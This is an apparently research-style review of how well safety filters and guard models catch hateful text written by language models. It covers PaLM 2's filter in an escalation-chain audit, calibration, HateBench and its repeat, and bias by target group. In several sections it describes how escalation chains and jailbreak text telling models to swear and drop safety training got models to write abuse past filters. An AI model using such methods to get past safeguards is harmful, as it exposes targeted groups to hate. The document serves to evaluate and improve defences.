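The researchers describe texts as "unsafe with high harm probability" in some places and "highly unsafe" in others, as if the two meant the same thing. According to Google's guide, the PaLM filter blocked content based on its probability of being unsafe, not its severity. One example in the guide is a pair of sentences, the first about a robot punching somebody and the second about a robot slashing somebody up. The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe.

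The guide defines PaLM's levels only in words, so the cut-offs in this example are invented. Suppose "low" starts at a probability of 0.25, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.8. A crude joke about Norlanders' cooking, with a swear word in it, scores 0.9. A memo in dry official language, proposing to drive all Norlanders out of the country by force, scores 0.4 because the classifier's training data contained little abuse written that way. A filter set to either "high" or "medium" blocks the joke and passes the memo.

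Suppose people rate the joke's harm at 2 out of 10 and the memo's at 9, if each is what it appears to be. Multiplying by the classifier's probabilities gives an expected harm of 1.8 for the joke and 3.6 for the memo, so the filter let through the text with twice the expected harm.

This explains how a severe text can pass, but it does little to justify PaLM 2's ratings. A call to exterminate Jews is certainly a harmful comment about an identity group, so its probability of being derogatory should be close to 1. A rating of "Low" is wrong whether the scale measures probability or severity.

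Some errors don't depend on anyone's view of severity. One passage in the draft consists mostly of sexual insults about Asian men and describes a sexual act, yet its rating for sexual content was "negligible".

### Calibration and ranking

Dutta and colleagues describe the filter's problem as a "calibration issue". If a well-calibrated classifier gives texts a 70% chance of being harmful, about 70% of them are. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute by sorting predictions into bins by confidence:

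error = sum over bins of (share of texts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Ranking is a different property. A classifier ranks well if it scores harmful texts higher than harmless ones, whatever the actual scores. Two hypothetical filters show how much the two properties can differ. Each is given 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful.

The first gives every harmful text a score of 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1. It ranks the texts perfectly, and a threshold of 0.2 separates them without error. But it is badly calibrated, because all texts scored 0.3 are harmful and none scored 0.1 are. With 10% of the texts harmful, its calibration error is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16, or 16%.

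The second gives every text 0.1. Since 10% of them are harmful, its calibration error is zero, yet it is useless as a filter.

A developer can often make up for poor calibration by moving the threshold, but no threshold can fix a bad ranking. If a filter scores a rude remark above a call for murder, any threshold that blocks the call for murder also blocks the remark.

### The YouTube comments

Dutta and colleagues' main evidence of a calibration issue is a comparison with ordinary text. They took 300,000 comments on YouTube news videos, 100,000 each from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and asked PaLM 2 whether each comment supported a minority group. The filter, again set to "high", blocked 1.95% of them, or about 5,850, mostly as toxic or derogatory.

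The paper prints three of the blocked comments. One complains that the left uses women as a shield from criticism, one is a barely coherent remark about Jewish and Christian relatives of politicians, and one rudely tells Muslims to be quieter. All three are mild compared with the calls for extermination that the filter let through.

This looks more like a ranking problem than a calibration problem. The comments got "high" and the calls for extermination got "medium" or "low", so any threshold strict enough to block the calls would also have blocked the comments. However, the context differed, because the filter rated each request and answer as a pair, and the comments were part of a yes-or-no question. Three comments are also too few to estimate how often such reversals happened. To measure that, people would have to label random samples of the blocked comments and the passed texts on the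 same scale.

Without such labels, the 1.95% doesn't measure the filter's error rate or how much abuse the comments contained. For comparison, the filter blocked 5.41% of the chains' first requests about ethnic groups. That is less than three times the rate for YouTube comments, although every one of the requests openly asked for toxic text.

A smaller test in the same draft shows that the ratings could be unstable. The researchers gave PaLM 2 six sentences in which a man with one of three Indian first names punched a Hindu or a Muslim. The filter blocked two of the six and rated both "high" for derogatory content. With another name, the sentence about punching a Muslim passed with a "negligible" rating. PaLM 2's answers also differed, and the filter withheld the blocked ones, so something the model wrote may have caused the difference in ratings. Either way, a one-line report of a punch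 got a higher rating than the passages in the table.

Even so, the chains alone can't show that the filter was badly calibrated in ordinary use. Suppose "medium" was meant to convey a probability of one half, and half of the texts rated "medium" in everyday traffic were harmful. The filter would be well calibrated on that traffic, but an audit that supplied only the harmful half would still find many vicious texts rated "medium". However, the filter also received the request for toxicity, which should have removed most of the uncertainty.

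### The comparison with Perspective

Dutta and colleagues also ran 12,700 of the chains' texts through Perspective and found that its toxicity scores correlated with PaLM 2's ratings, both for the "toxic" rating and for the highest of the six ratings. They conjecture that the filter's calibration issue may come from a similar one in Perspective, but say this needs deeper investigation.

The correlation is weak support for the conjecture, because two accurate classifiers would also agree. Evidence of a shared flaw would be that both systems give low scores to the same texts that people consider severe, and do so more often than two unrelated classifiers would. The sample also leaves out everything that the filter rated "high".

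The suggested link between Perspective and Google's filter also has a gap. According to the draft, Google used Perspective's scores to mark the toxicity of a small part of PaLM 2's training text. That could have influenced what the model wrote, but it doesn't establish that Google trained the filter on those scores. The two systems might instead share a design, since Google's guide refers developers to Jigsaw, which built Perspective, for more on probability and severity.

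If Perspective has such a flaw, many other projects may have inherited it. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate them. Such a flaw is especially hard to find when the same classifier filters a model's training data and then evaluates its output.

Little time remains to test this with Perspective itself, which closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it is not helping users migrate.

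### What a stricter threshold would have caught

A developer who had kept PaLM's default settings would have seen far less of this material. Google's guide describes those defaults inconsistently. Its table of settings lists blocking at "low" and above for derogatory and toxic content and at "medium" and above for the other four categories, while its overview lists "medium" and above for all six. The defaults may also have differed when the researchers ran the chains in 2023.

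The ratings in the draft by Dutta and colleagues allow a rough test of both versions. A filter that blocked "medium" and above in every category would have stopped 40 of the 46 passages. The six it would have let through include the call to eradicate Democrats and two passages about the inferiority of women. The stricter defaults in the table would have stopped all 46, because every passage is rated at least "low" for derogatory content. The researchers chose these passages as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for the whole collection.

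Stricter settings would also have ended most chains early. A chain reaches its fifth text only if the first four pass the filter, so the model would never have written many of the worst texts.

Stricter settings would probably also have produced more false positives, as the six sentences about a punch suggest. The table's defaults would have blocked four of them instead of two, and setting every category to "low" would have blocked all six.

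The study did not measure how many harmless comments a stricter threshold would block, though the researchers had most of the data they needed. PaLM 2 returned all six ratings for anything it let through, so they could have counted how many of the other 294,000 or so YouTube comments had a "medium" or "low" rating. People could then have checked a sample for harmless ones. Whether blocking at "medium" would remove another 1% of comments or another 20% matters a great deal to someone running a comment section.

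The audit therefore tests the ratings fairly but poorly represents what most PaLM users would have seen. Google offered the "high" setting, and a developer who chose it could reasonably expect it to block a call for genocide.

### Google's filters now

The Gemini API, which replaced PaLM's, has five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and, more recently, attempts to bypass the filters. Google still blocks by probability in this service and uses the robot example.

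The defaults have become looser. In July 2024, Google's guide listed blocking content rated "medium" or above as the default for all categories. By November 2025, the default for newer stable models was no blocking, with some exceptions for election-related content. The adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later, which Google attributes to the model's "inherent safety". Separate protections, such as those against content that endangers children, stay on. Anyone who ran the escalation chains on a new Gemini model with default settings would mainly be testing whether the model refuses.

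Google's platform for businesses comes closer to solving the problem of the Norlander memo because it scores each text for severity as well as probability. By default, the API blocks a text if either score reaches the chosen level, so a memo with a probability of 0.4 and a "high" severity would no longer get through. However, the severity score is also a classifier's estimate, and a classifier that fails to recognise the memo as hateful may not rate it as severe either.

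Google's sample code for this platform includes a false positive. The code instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and to suggest disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In one sample result, the filter blocked the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72, although Google defines harassment as comments aimed at another individual. In another, the same request got a harassment score of 0.0003 and passed.

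These changes have helped auditors somewhat. Google says that on its business platform it does not update the adjustable filter for a model after releasing that model, so a second team could test the same filter. But the filter returns no ratings when it is off, and Google restricts access to the setting that returns ratings without blocking anything.

### How well newer classifiers are calibrated

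Calibration is easier to study in guard models, language models trained to act as safety classifiers, because many of them are open. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 sets of requests and answers. They left out commercial services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. The same caution applies to PaLM 2's ratings.

The guard models were usually overconfident. Even the lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. The error also depended on which model had written the answer. Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an error of 5.8% on answers by Qwen and 39.4% on answers by Zephyr, one of the models that complied in the escalation chains. A threshold that works for one chatbot may therefore work badly for another.

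A larger comparison by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, separates ranking from calibration. They measure ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds and is 100 for a perfect ranking. These are five of the 13 models:

| Guard model | Ranking (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
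| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 25.8% |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best, but its probabilities are less reliable than those of Llama Guard 3, which ranks them considerably worse. LLaDA-Guard, the best calibrated of the 13, is the researchers' own model. Poor calibration can weaken a filter, as it did with ShieldGemma 2B, a guard model from Google. On the BeaverTails set of answers, its ranking score was 86.8, but its F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 25.2 out of 100. That threshold was wrong for the model's probabilities, so the filter lost much of the model's ability to tell the texts apart.

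A model's calibration also depends on the test. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes the Granite Guardian models as relatively well calibrated. This seems to contradict the table, but the paper used BeaverTails, where Lek and colleagues also found Granite Guardian 2B better calibrated than Llama Guard 3. Granite Guardian 2B has such a bad average mainly because its calibration error was 65% on harmless requests that merely look unsafe. In the same paper, extra training meant to make verdicts less sensitive to wording cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35–40%.

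Reasoning before the verdict doesn't necessarily help a guard model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that writes out its reasoning were practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless texts, it kept about a tenth of its recall. A simpler guard model that gave only a score had a calibration error of 4.3%, and one adjustment to its scores reduced that to 1.5%.

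None of these measures accounts for severity, because the test sets label each text only as safe or unsafe. A perfectly calibrated guard model could correctly give both an insult and a call for genocide a 0.99 probability of being unsafe.

Calibration can help a developer see which verdicts to distrust. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a filter that decides only when it is confident and passes other cases to a person or a stronger model. Training the classifier for calibration helped a confidence threshold chosen on one kind of text work on others. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the simpler model's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it handed off the half of cases it was least sure about. PaLM 2's "medium" rating could have been used in the same way, to send calls for extermination to a reviewer. The reviewer would also have received everything else rated "medium", and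 nobody has published how much that was.

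## How well separate classifiers detect hate written by models

PaLM 2's ratings came from Google's own filter, which may have been unusually poor. Researchers have since tested other classifiers on hateful text written by language models. Many of these classifiers were trained on comments written by people, so they might miss hateful text that a model phrases differently.

### HateBench

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected text from six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT). It asked each model to say something about 34 identity groups, defined by race, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Half of the requests asked for something negative, and half for something neutral or positive. Two thirds of the requests also included extra text that told the model to swear a lot and was meant to switch off its safety training.

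The six models gave 11,016 answers, 1,836 each. Two of the researchers labelled each answer as hate, not hate or a refusal, using the United Nations' definition of hate, and a third settled disagreements. Setting aside the 3,178 refusals left 3,641 hateful answers and 4,197 that were not hateful. Plain requests, without the extra text, produced only 340 of the hateful answers.

The researchers then ran eight classifiers over the answers. For Perspective, they used its "identity attack" score, which measures something closer to hate speech than its toxicity score does. TweetHate, an open classifier trained on 13 collections of tweets, had the highest F1 at 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852, Meta's LFTW 0.825 and Perspective 0.821, while the other four scored between 0.730 and 0.785.

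OpenAI's service caught 90% of the hateful answers and Perspective caught 87%. Google's filter, at its weakest setting, stopped at most about one in six exchanges in PaLM 2's chains. The texts and thresholds differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that existing classifiers could have caught much of what PaLM 2 wrote.

The classifiers generally did better on hate written by models than on a collection of social media comments written by people, where Perspective scored 0.679 and TweetHate 0.742.

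### The low scores on GPT-4

Shen and colleagues infer that classifiers struggle to identify hate from newer, more capable models. Perspective's F1 score was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and the score of OpenAI's service fell from 0.905 to 0.658.

Their own figures point to a different problem. They also report how often Perspective was right about harmless answers, and combining that with F1 gives an estimate of how much hate it caught:

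| Source of text | Hateful answers caught by Perspective | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harmless answers with swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 94% | 18.5% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | about 98% | 53.7% | 53% |

Perspective caught nearly all of GPT-4's hate. Its score fell because it also flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless answers. The last column suggests this happened because GPT-4 often swore as instructed but said something kind, such as an expletive-filled compliment to women. Shen and colleagues name the swearing and GPT-4's less natural phrasing as causes, but they still describe the result as a failure to detect hate. The result is better evidence that Perspective overreacts to swear words. TweetHate's score fell much less, from 0.840 on GPT-3.5 to 0.824 on GPT-4.

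Scores also varied by group. Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for text about gay people to 0.933 for text about Christians. To find which words most affected the classifiers' scores, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured the change. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's service, so a friendly sentence containing it may be more likely to be flagged as hateful.

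The comparison between groups is rough because the texts about each group differed. About 61% of the answers about Christians were hateful, compared with 38% of those about gay people, and the harmless answers may not have been equally easy to classify. On comments written by people, Perspective did better with those about gay people (0.804) than those about straight people (0.757), the reverse of its results on model-written text.

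### How much hate newer models produced

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment with the same six models and three others, for a total of 16,524 answers. They couldn't label that many by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Model | Hateful answers, original study | Hateful answers, repeat | Refusals, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
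| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

Each model again received 1,836 requests. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, which is an open model, produced no hate at all.

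The two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, gave 315 and 316 harmless answers respectively. Each had received 306 plain requests for something neutral or positive, so they probably answered those and refused nearly everything else, including friendly requests that carried the extra text. If so, they may have refused because they recognised that text, not because of what they were asked to say about a group. The zeros are good evidence that these models resist a crude and well-known kind of attack, but weaker evidence that they would resist an escalation chain, which starts with a bland sentence.

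At least 335 of Mistral 7B's 1,253 hateful answers came in response to requests for something neutral or positive, since only 918 of the 1,836 requests asked for something negative. The extra text, which encouraged insults, probably caused this, though the judge may also have mislabelled some harmless answers. Mistral 7B's high total is consistent with its behaviour in the escalation chains.

Becker and colleagues ran the same versions of the four older open models as the original study, which makes those models a useful check on the method. Their output should have been similar, yet OPT's hateful answers rose from 310 to 742 and its recorded refusals fell from 703 to 24. OPT was never trained to refuse, so the original researchers may have counted garbled or irrelevant answers as refusals, but they didn't publish those answers, so nobody can check. Small differences between the two columns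 therefore mean little. The fall to zero for GPT-4 is more meaningful, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to OpenAI having closed the loophole that the extra text relied on.

### The classifiers' scores in the repeat

OpenAI's newer moderation model had the highest F1 on the new answers, 0.891, followed by Perspective at 0.835 and TweetHate at 0.824. Becker and colleagues caution that the labels for these answers also came from an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's classifier. On the original answers, which people had labelled, OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.838, just behind TweetHate's 0.844.

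Some apparent changes between the studies are probably due to different ways of calculating F1. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, while the repeat's figures match the score for hateful text alone. On the same answers from GPT-3.5, Perspective's scores work out at about 0.93 for hateful text and 0.82 for harmless text, which average to the 0.878 in the original study. The repeat reports 0.933 and describes it as an improvement. For OPT, where hate was much rarer, the same change of formula would lower the score, and the repeat does report a fall, from 0.715 to 0.593.

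The repeat study also concludes that classifiers still perform worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But GPT-5-nano wrote no hate, so its answers can only show how often a classifier raises a false alarm.

The original paper gave no thresholds, so Becker and colleagues chose the threshold for each classifier that gave the best F1. For TweetHate, LFTW and the two Detoxify classifiers, a wide range of thresholds worked about equally well. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain needed low thresholds within a narrow range, so leaving them at 0.5 would have given much worse results.

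In the repeat study, nearly every classifier did badly on text about gay people at the chosen thresholds, but the counts reported for Perspective can't be correct as described. It was said to have correctly flagged 87 hateful samples and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one in which the speaker was glad to be gay. That would make only 15% of its flags right, but it also adds up to 595 flags, when there were only 222 samples about gay people in the original set and 314 in the new one. The researchers blamed their own thresholds, because the problem disappeared when they returned to the original study's results. It is still plausible that Perspective flags too much harmless text about gay people, given how much the word "gay" moved the scores in the original study.

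Both studies also found that small changes to hateful text often got it past the classifiers.

### Changing only the group

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) audited classifiers for bias using HateCheck, a public set of test sentences from 2021. They filled 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

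The four language models tested as classifiers were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole of HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences classified correctly and the share of harmless sentences classified correctly.

Despite that high average, error rates differed between groups, and Wang and Song measured the gap as excess error. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other groups from the error for the group in question, then averaged the differences over all templates. Suppose a classifier reads ten hateful templates, each filled in for women, Muslims and immigrants, and misses three about women, one about Muslims and none about immigrants. Its error rates are 30%, 10% and 0%. The excess error for women is 30 minus the average of 10 and 0, or 25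 percentage points. For Muslims it is 10 minus 15, or −5 points, and for immigrants it is 0 minus 20, or −20 points.

On the real templates, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than statements about the average other group, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Over 325 hateful templates, that is about 27 more misses for Hy4 and 14 more for DeepSeek. GLM had a smaller gap of 1.6 points, and MiniMax had no clear gap. Only the name of the group changed between statements, so it must have caused the difference.

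Holding the wording constant also showed that an apparent bias in GLM was mostly an artefact. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 false positives for Black people contained slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. HateBench's scores by group could contain similar artefacts, since the wording of its texts varied freely.

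The models gave a reason with each verdict. When Hy4 missed a statement about women, it often described the statement as a personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but it described the same statement about another group as an attack on that group. This contrast appeared in 22 of 30 missed templates. A stated reason may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, but the verdicts were inconsistent too.

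Some of these sentences are ambiguous. A threat to kill "that woman" may be aimed at one person and not motivated by hatred of women. But it is hard to defend reading the threat that way when the target is a woman and treating the same threat against a trans person as hate speech.

The study is limited to four models from companies based in China and to short English test sentences. The sentences have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them, in which case 0.95 overstates how well it would do on new text. Shen and colleagues suspected the same of OpenAI's moderation service, which scored 0.999 on HateCheck.

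If the gap for women holds for longer text, it matters for escalation chains, because women were among PaLM 2's most frequent targets. A filter with this gap would miss more of those attacks, and anyone counting targets in the text that passed would overestimate the share of the model's attacks aimed at women.

### Why a definition did not fix it

One remedy is to tell the model what counts as hate speech. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex and gender identity as protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, though the results don't rule out a reduction of about four points.

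The definition listed protected groups, which the models could mostly identify already. They recognised women as a protected group but mistook a statement about women for one about a single woman, and the list does not help correct that mistake.

The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 applied it strictly. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because it missed 13 statements it had previously caught.

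Studies of antisemitism have had mixed results with definitions as well. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets that people had labelled using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. Giving the models that definition left most of their scores unchanged or slightly lower. Adding examples to the definition helped most models in one set-up, but not reliably across others. Prompts that asked the models to make specific checks, such as whether the author was quoting somebody or raising awareness, worked better. Even so, the highest F1 for finding antisemitic tweets in the whole set was 0.66.

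By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions could help models sort reports of incidents into types such as denigration, bullying or vandalism. They helped most with incidents that involved rhetoric. Definitions of "bullying" and "denigration" give a model new information, because it has no other way to determine where an organisation draws the line between them. A definition of antisemitism adds less, because the model probably has a working concept of it already, and its errors come from applying that concept to sarcasm, quotation and news reports.

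### When classifiers disagree

Whether a sentence is flagged as hateful can depend as much on the classifier as on the text. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Fasching and Lelkes assembled more than 1.3 million sentences from interchangeable parts. A typical hateful sentence contained "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to act.

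On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. For example, Mistral's service gave sentences about Christians an average score of 0.970, while OpenAI's gave them 0.814 and Perspective gave them 0.588.

These scores exaggerate how much the systems disagree in practice, because the systems use different thresholds for flagging text. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text that scored 0.40 or higher and Mistral's text that scored about 0.63 or higher, so both average scores for Christians are well above the thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes also treated Perspective's toxicity score as a hate score, which Hartmann and colleagues warn against. Perspective measures toxicity, so a low score for a politely worded insult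 is not necessarily an error.

Not every difference in scores between groups is a bias. The systems scored attacks on people for their sexual orientation higher (0.822 on average) than attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500), which is consistent with most definitions of hate speech.

The study has no human labels to show which classifier was right, and some cases are hard to judge. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. The researchers count high scores on such sentences as false positives, but praise for the Klan is not harmless, and many moderators would want it flagged.

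Another weakness of general models as classifiers is that they sometimes refuse to classify text. Mistral Large frequently refused to score sentences that contained slurs, and in the antisemitism study by Patel and colleagues, Gemma 12B gave no usable verdict in about 15% of cases. Someone testing a filter can easily overlook missing verdicts, which are most likely on the worst text.

### Current guard models

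*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a guard model for answers, compares several rivals by their average F1 across six sets of answers:

| Guard model | Average F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 80.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 65.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.3 |

The test sets cover harm in general, so a guard could score 83.6 by recognising instructions for crimes while doing worse on hate. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports results by type of harm for a wide range of current guards, but its set of answers contains no hate speech.

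Guards with high detection rates can also flag many harmless requests. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on a thousand requests that look toxic but are meant to be harmless, chosen as the hardest of their kind. Versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 73% and 82% of them, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about 91%. The paper's own two guards flagged 7% and 15%, and the larger one came within about one F1 point of Qwen3Guard 4B on harmful text. The developer was comparing its own product with its rivals. The test was also built to cause false alarms, so ordinary users would see far fewer. Still, the comparison suggests that some leading guards react more to the subject of a request than to its purpose.

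Tests on escalation chains are hard to interpret because almost every text in a chain is toxic. A guard that flagged every mention of a religion would score nearly perfectly.

### What a whole conversation adds

Most of these tests give the classifier a single text, or one request with its answer. That was nearly enough context in the original escalation audit, because each request included the model's previous text.

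In an ordinary chat, the information needed to recognize hate is spread across several messages. The user may write only "again, but stronger", and the model may answer that "they" should be gone by spring. A classifier can't determine from this exchange alone whether "they" are people, but if it is given the whole conversation, it can find the group named earlier.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can also detect whether it is escalating or calming down. A blunt opinion about Norlanders might be tolerable at the end of an argument that has been cooling down, but more worrying as the fourth step from a joke towards a threat. Earlier turns may also show patterns that the final exchange doesn't, such as the model refusing twice before it complied, or leaving blanks in a template and completing it three answers later.

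Scoring answers together also has a statistical advantage, because a filter that scores each answer alone doesn't account for how risk accumulates across them. Suppose a filter blocks at 0.5 and passes five answers in a row that each score 0.4. If the scores were calibrated and the answers unrelated, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Successive versions of one text are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, and could be as low as 40% if either all five were harmful or none were.

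A classifier may wrongly flag a conversation as escalating just because it is long. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a related error in discussions between people. In threads of news comments, toxicity as judged by human raters fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. When two of Anthropic's Claude models labelled the comments, toxicity rose by 0.93 points per level for Haiku and 1.24 for Sonnet. Most of the distortion came from harmless comments, which the models flagged more often the deeper they were in a thread. Older text classifiers showed no comparable rise.

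By the fifth level of reply, Haiku's labels had added 4.7 points to measured toxicity, in a collection where only 7.6% of comments were toxic. These were threads between people, but a researcher who used a model to score each step of a chat with a model could make the same mistake and report an escalation that the labels had partly created. Sensible precautions would be to score the steps in shuffled order without their step numbers, and to run a set of neutral rewrites through the same labeller.

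### Classifiers and escalation chains

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that had run current guard models on escalation chains. The original audit by Dutta and colleagues relied on PaLM 2's own ratings and a comparison with Perspective. The later study of mental health groups used Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model rather than a guard, to label Mistral's chains. *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (2025) includes toxicity scores for sentences that three older models had rewritten up to 15 times. This is similar to an escalation chain, but the paper doesn't test the classifiers.

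OpenAI's newer moderation model caught 87% of the hateful answers in the repeat of HateBench, which allows a guess at how a filter would affect the chains. If a filter caught the same share of a chain's texts at every step, most chains would end at the first answer, and the average depth would be (1 − 0.87)/0.87, or about 0.15 steps, compared with 5.1 for PaLM 2.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because misses cluster. Each text in a chain builds on the last, so a filter that fails to recognise one version may well fail on the next. If 2% of chains took a form that the filter never recognised and ran for 20 steps each, they would add 0.4 steps to the average, more than all the other chains combined. Polite demands to remove a group's rights and templates with blanks are likely candidates for such forms.

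The test would be fairly easy to run because the responses are already saved. Researchers could draw a random sample from each step, have people label it by severity and kind of harm, and run several guards on it, once with only the single exchange and once with the whole chain. To count false alarms, they would also need harmless text about the same groups, such as neutral rewrites of the same starting sentences. It would be better to start with the chains from the open models, since no filter removed any of their text.

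## Human ratings and models' own verdicts

Most tests of a classifier compare its verdicts with human labels. Three kinds of disagreement are easily confused in these comparisons. An automatic rating may differ from a human one, two people may rate the same text differently, and a model may write text that it labels as hateful when asked to judge it. A better classifier would bring automatic ratings closer to human ones, but it wouldn't make people agree with each other or stop a model from writing abuse.

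### Who judged the audit's texts

One social scientist, rather than a panel of raters, did all the reading in the escalation audit. The mismatch that Dutta and colleagues report is therefore between the ratings from Google's filter and the researchers' own reading. The paper describes no test in which PaLM 2 labeled its own texts, so the mismatch doesn't show PaLM 2 contradicting itself.

For a call to kill the members of a religion, one reader is enough, and the audit's central finding rests on texts like this.

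More raters would matter for the milder texts, where one person's reading can't settle whether the filter's rating is fair. One passage in the researchers' draft complains that universities favour Chinese applicants, and another describes climate activists as spoilt and hostile to science. The filter rated both "low" for derogatory content. Some readers would see a racist stereotype in the first passage, and others a crude complaint about admissions. Many definitions of hate speech don't cover attacks on activists. "Low" could therefore be a fair rating for either passage.

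Because only one expert read the texts, there is also no way to estimate how much the audit's hand counts depend on that reader. In the sample of 300 texts about killing, the expert found no disclaimer in 241, or 80.3%. If a second reader had counted a vague remark in 20 of those 241 as a disclaimer, the share would have fallen to 73.7%.

A panel of lay raters might have judged Google's filter more harshly than the expert did. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, cites an earlier finding that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both groups receive training.

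### A model judge against human labels

The repeat of HateBench provides a direct comparison between automatic and human labels. Becker and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5-mini, relabel the 7,838 answers that people had labelled in the original study. It gave the same label in 6,772 cases, or 86.4%:

| Human label | Judge: hate | Judge: not hate | Judge: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 3,342 | 270 | 29 |
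| Not hate | 748 | 3,430 | 19 |

The judge's main fault was flagging too much. It labelled 18% of the harmless answers as hateful and 7% of the hateful ones as harmless, so it counted 12% more hateful answers than the human raters did. Google's filter was too lenient when it gave low ratings to calls for extermination. The judge chose a label while the filter estimated a probability, but their errors show that automatic ratings aren't always too lenient.

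Over-flagging would have little effect on a count of toxic texts in an escalation chain, where nearly every text is toxic. It would matter more in a comparison with neutral rewrites, because at the same error rate the judge would wrongly label about 180 of 1,000 harmless texts as hateful. The real number might be lower, since many of HateBench's harmless answers contained swearing and neutral rewrites usually wouldn't.

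Becker and colleagues also checked 100 new answers from each of their nine models by hand. The judge agreed with the human raters on 87.6% of these 900 answers. It again labelled more answers as hateful than they did, about 275 compared with about 235, based on its precision and recall. If the same ratio holds for the whole collection, the true number of hateful answers is about 4,300, not the reported 5,054.

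The judge also mislabeled 33 refusals as harmless answers. Seventeen of these came from GPT-4 and were the only mismatches on its text, so GPT-4's refusal rate in the repeat may be closer to 79% than the reported 62%. The human ratings confirmed the scores of zero hateful answers for GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. For the latter two models, the judge's labels matched the human ratings on every answer.

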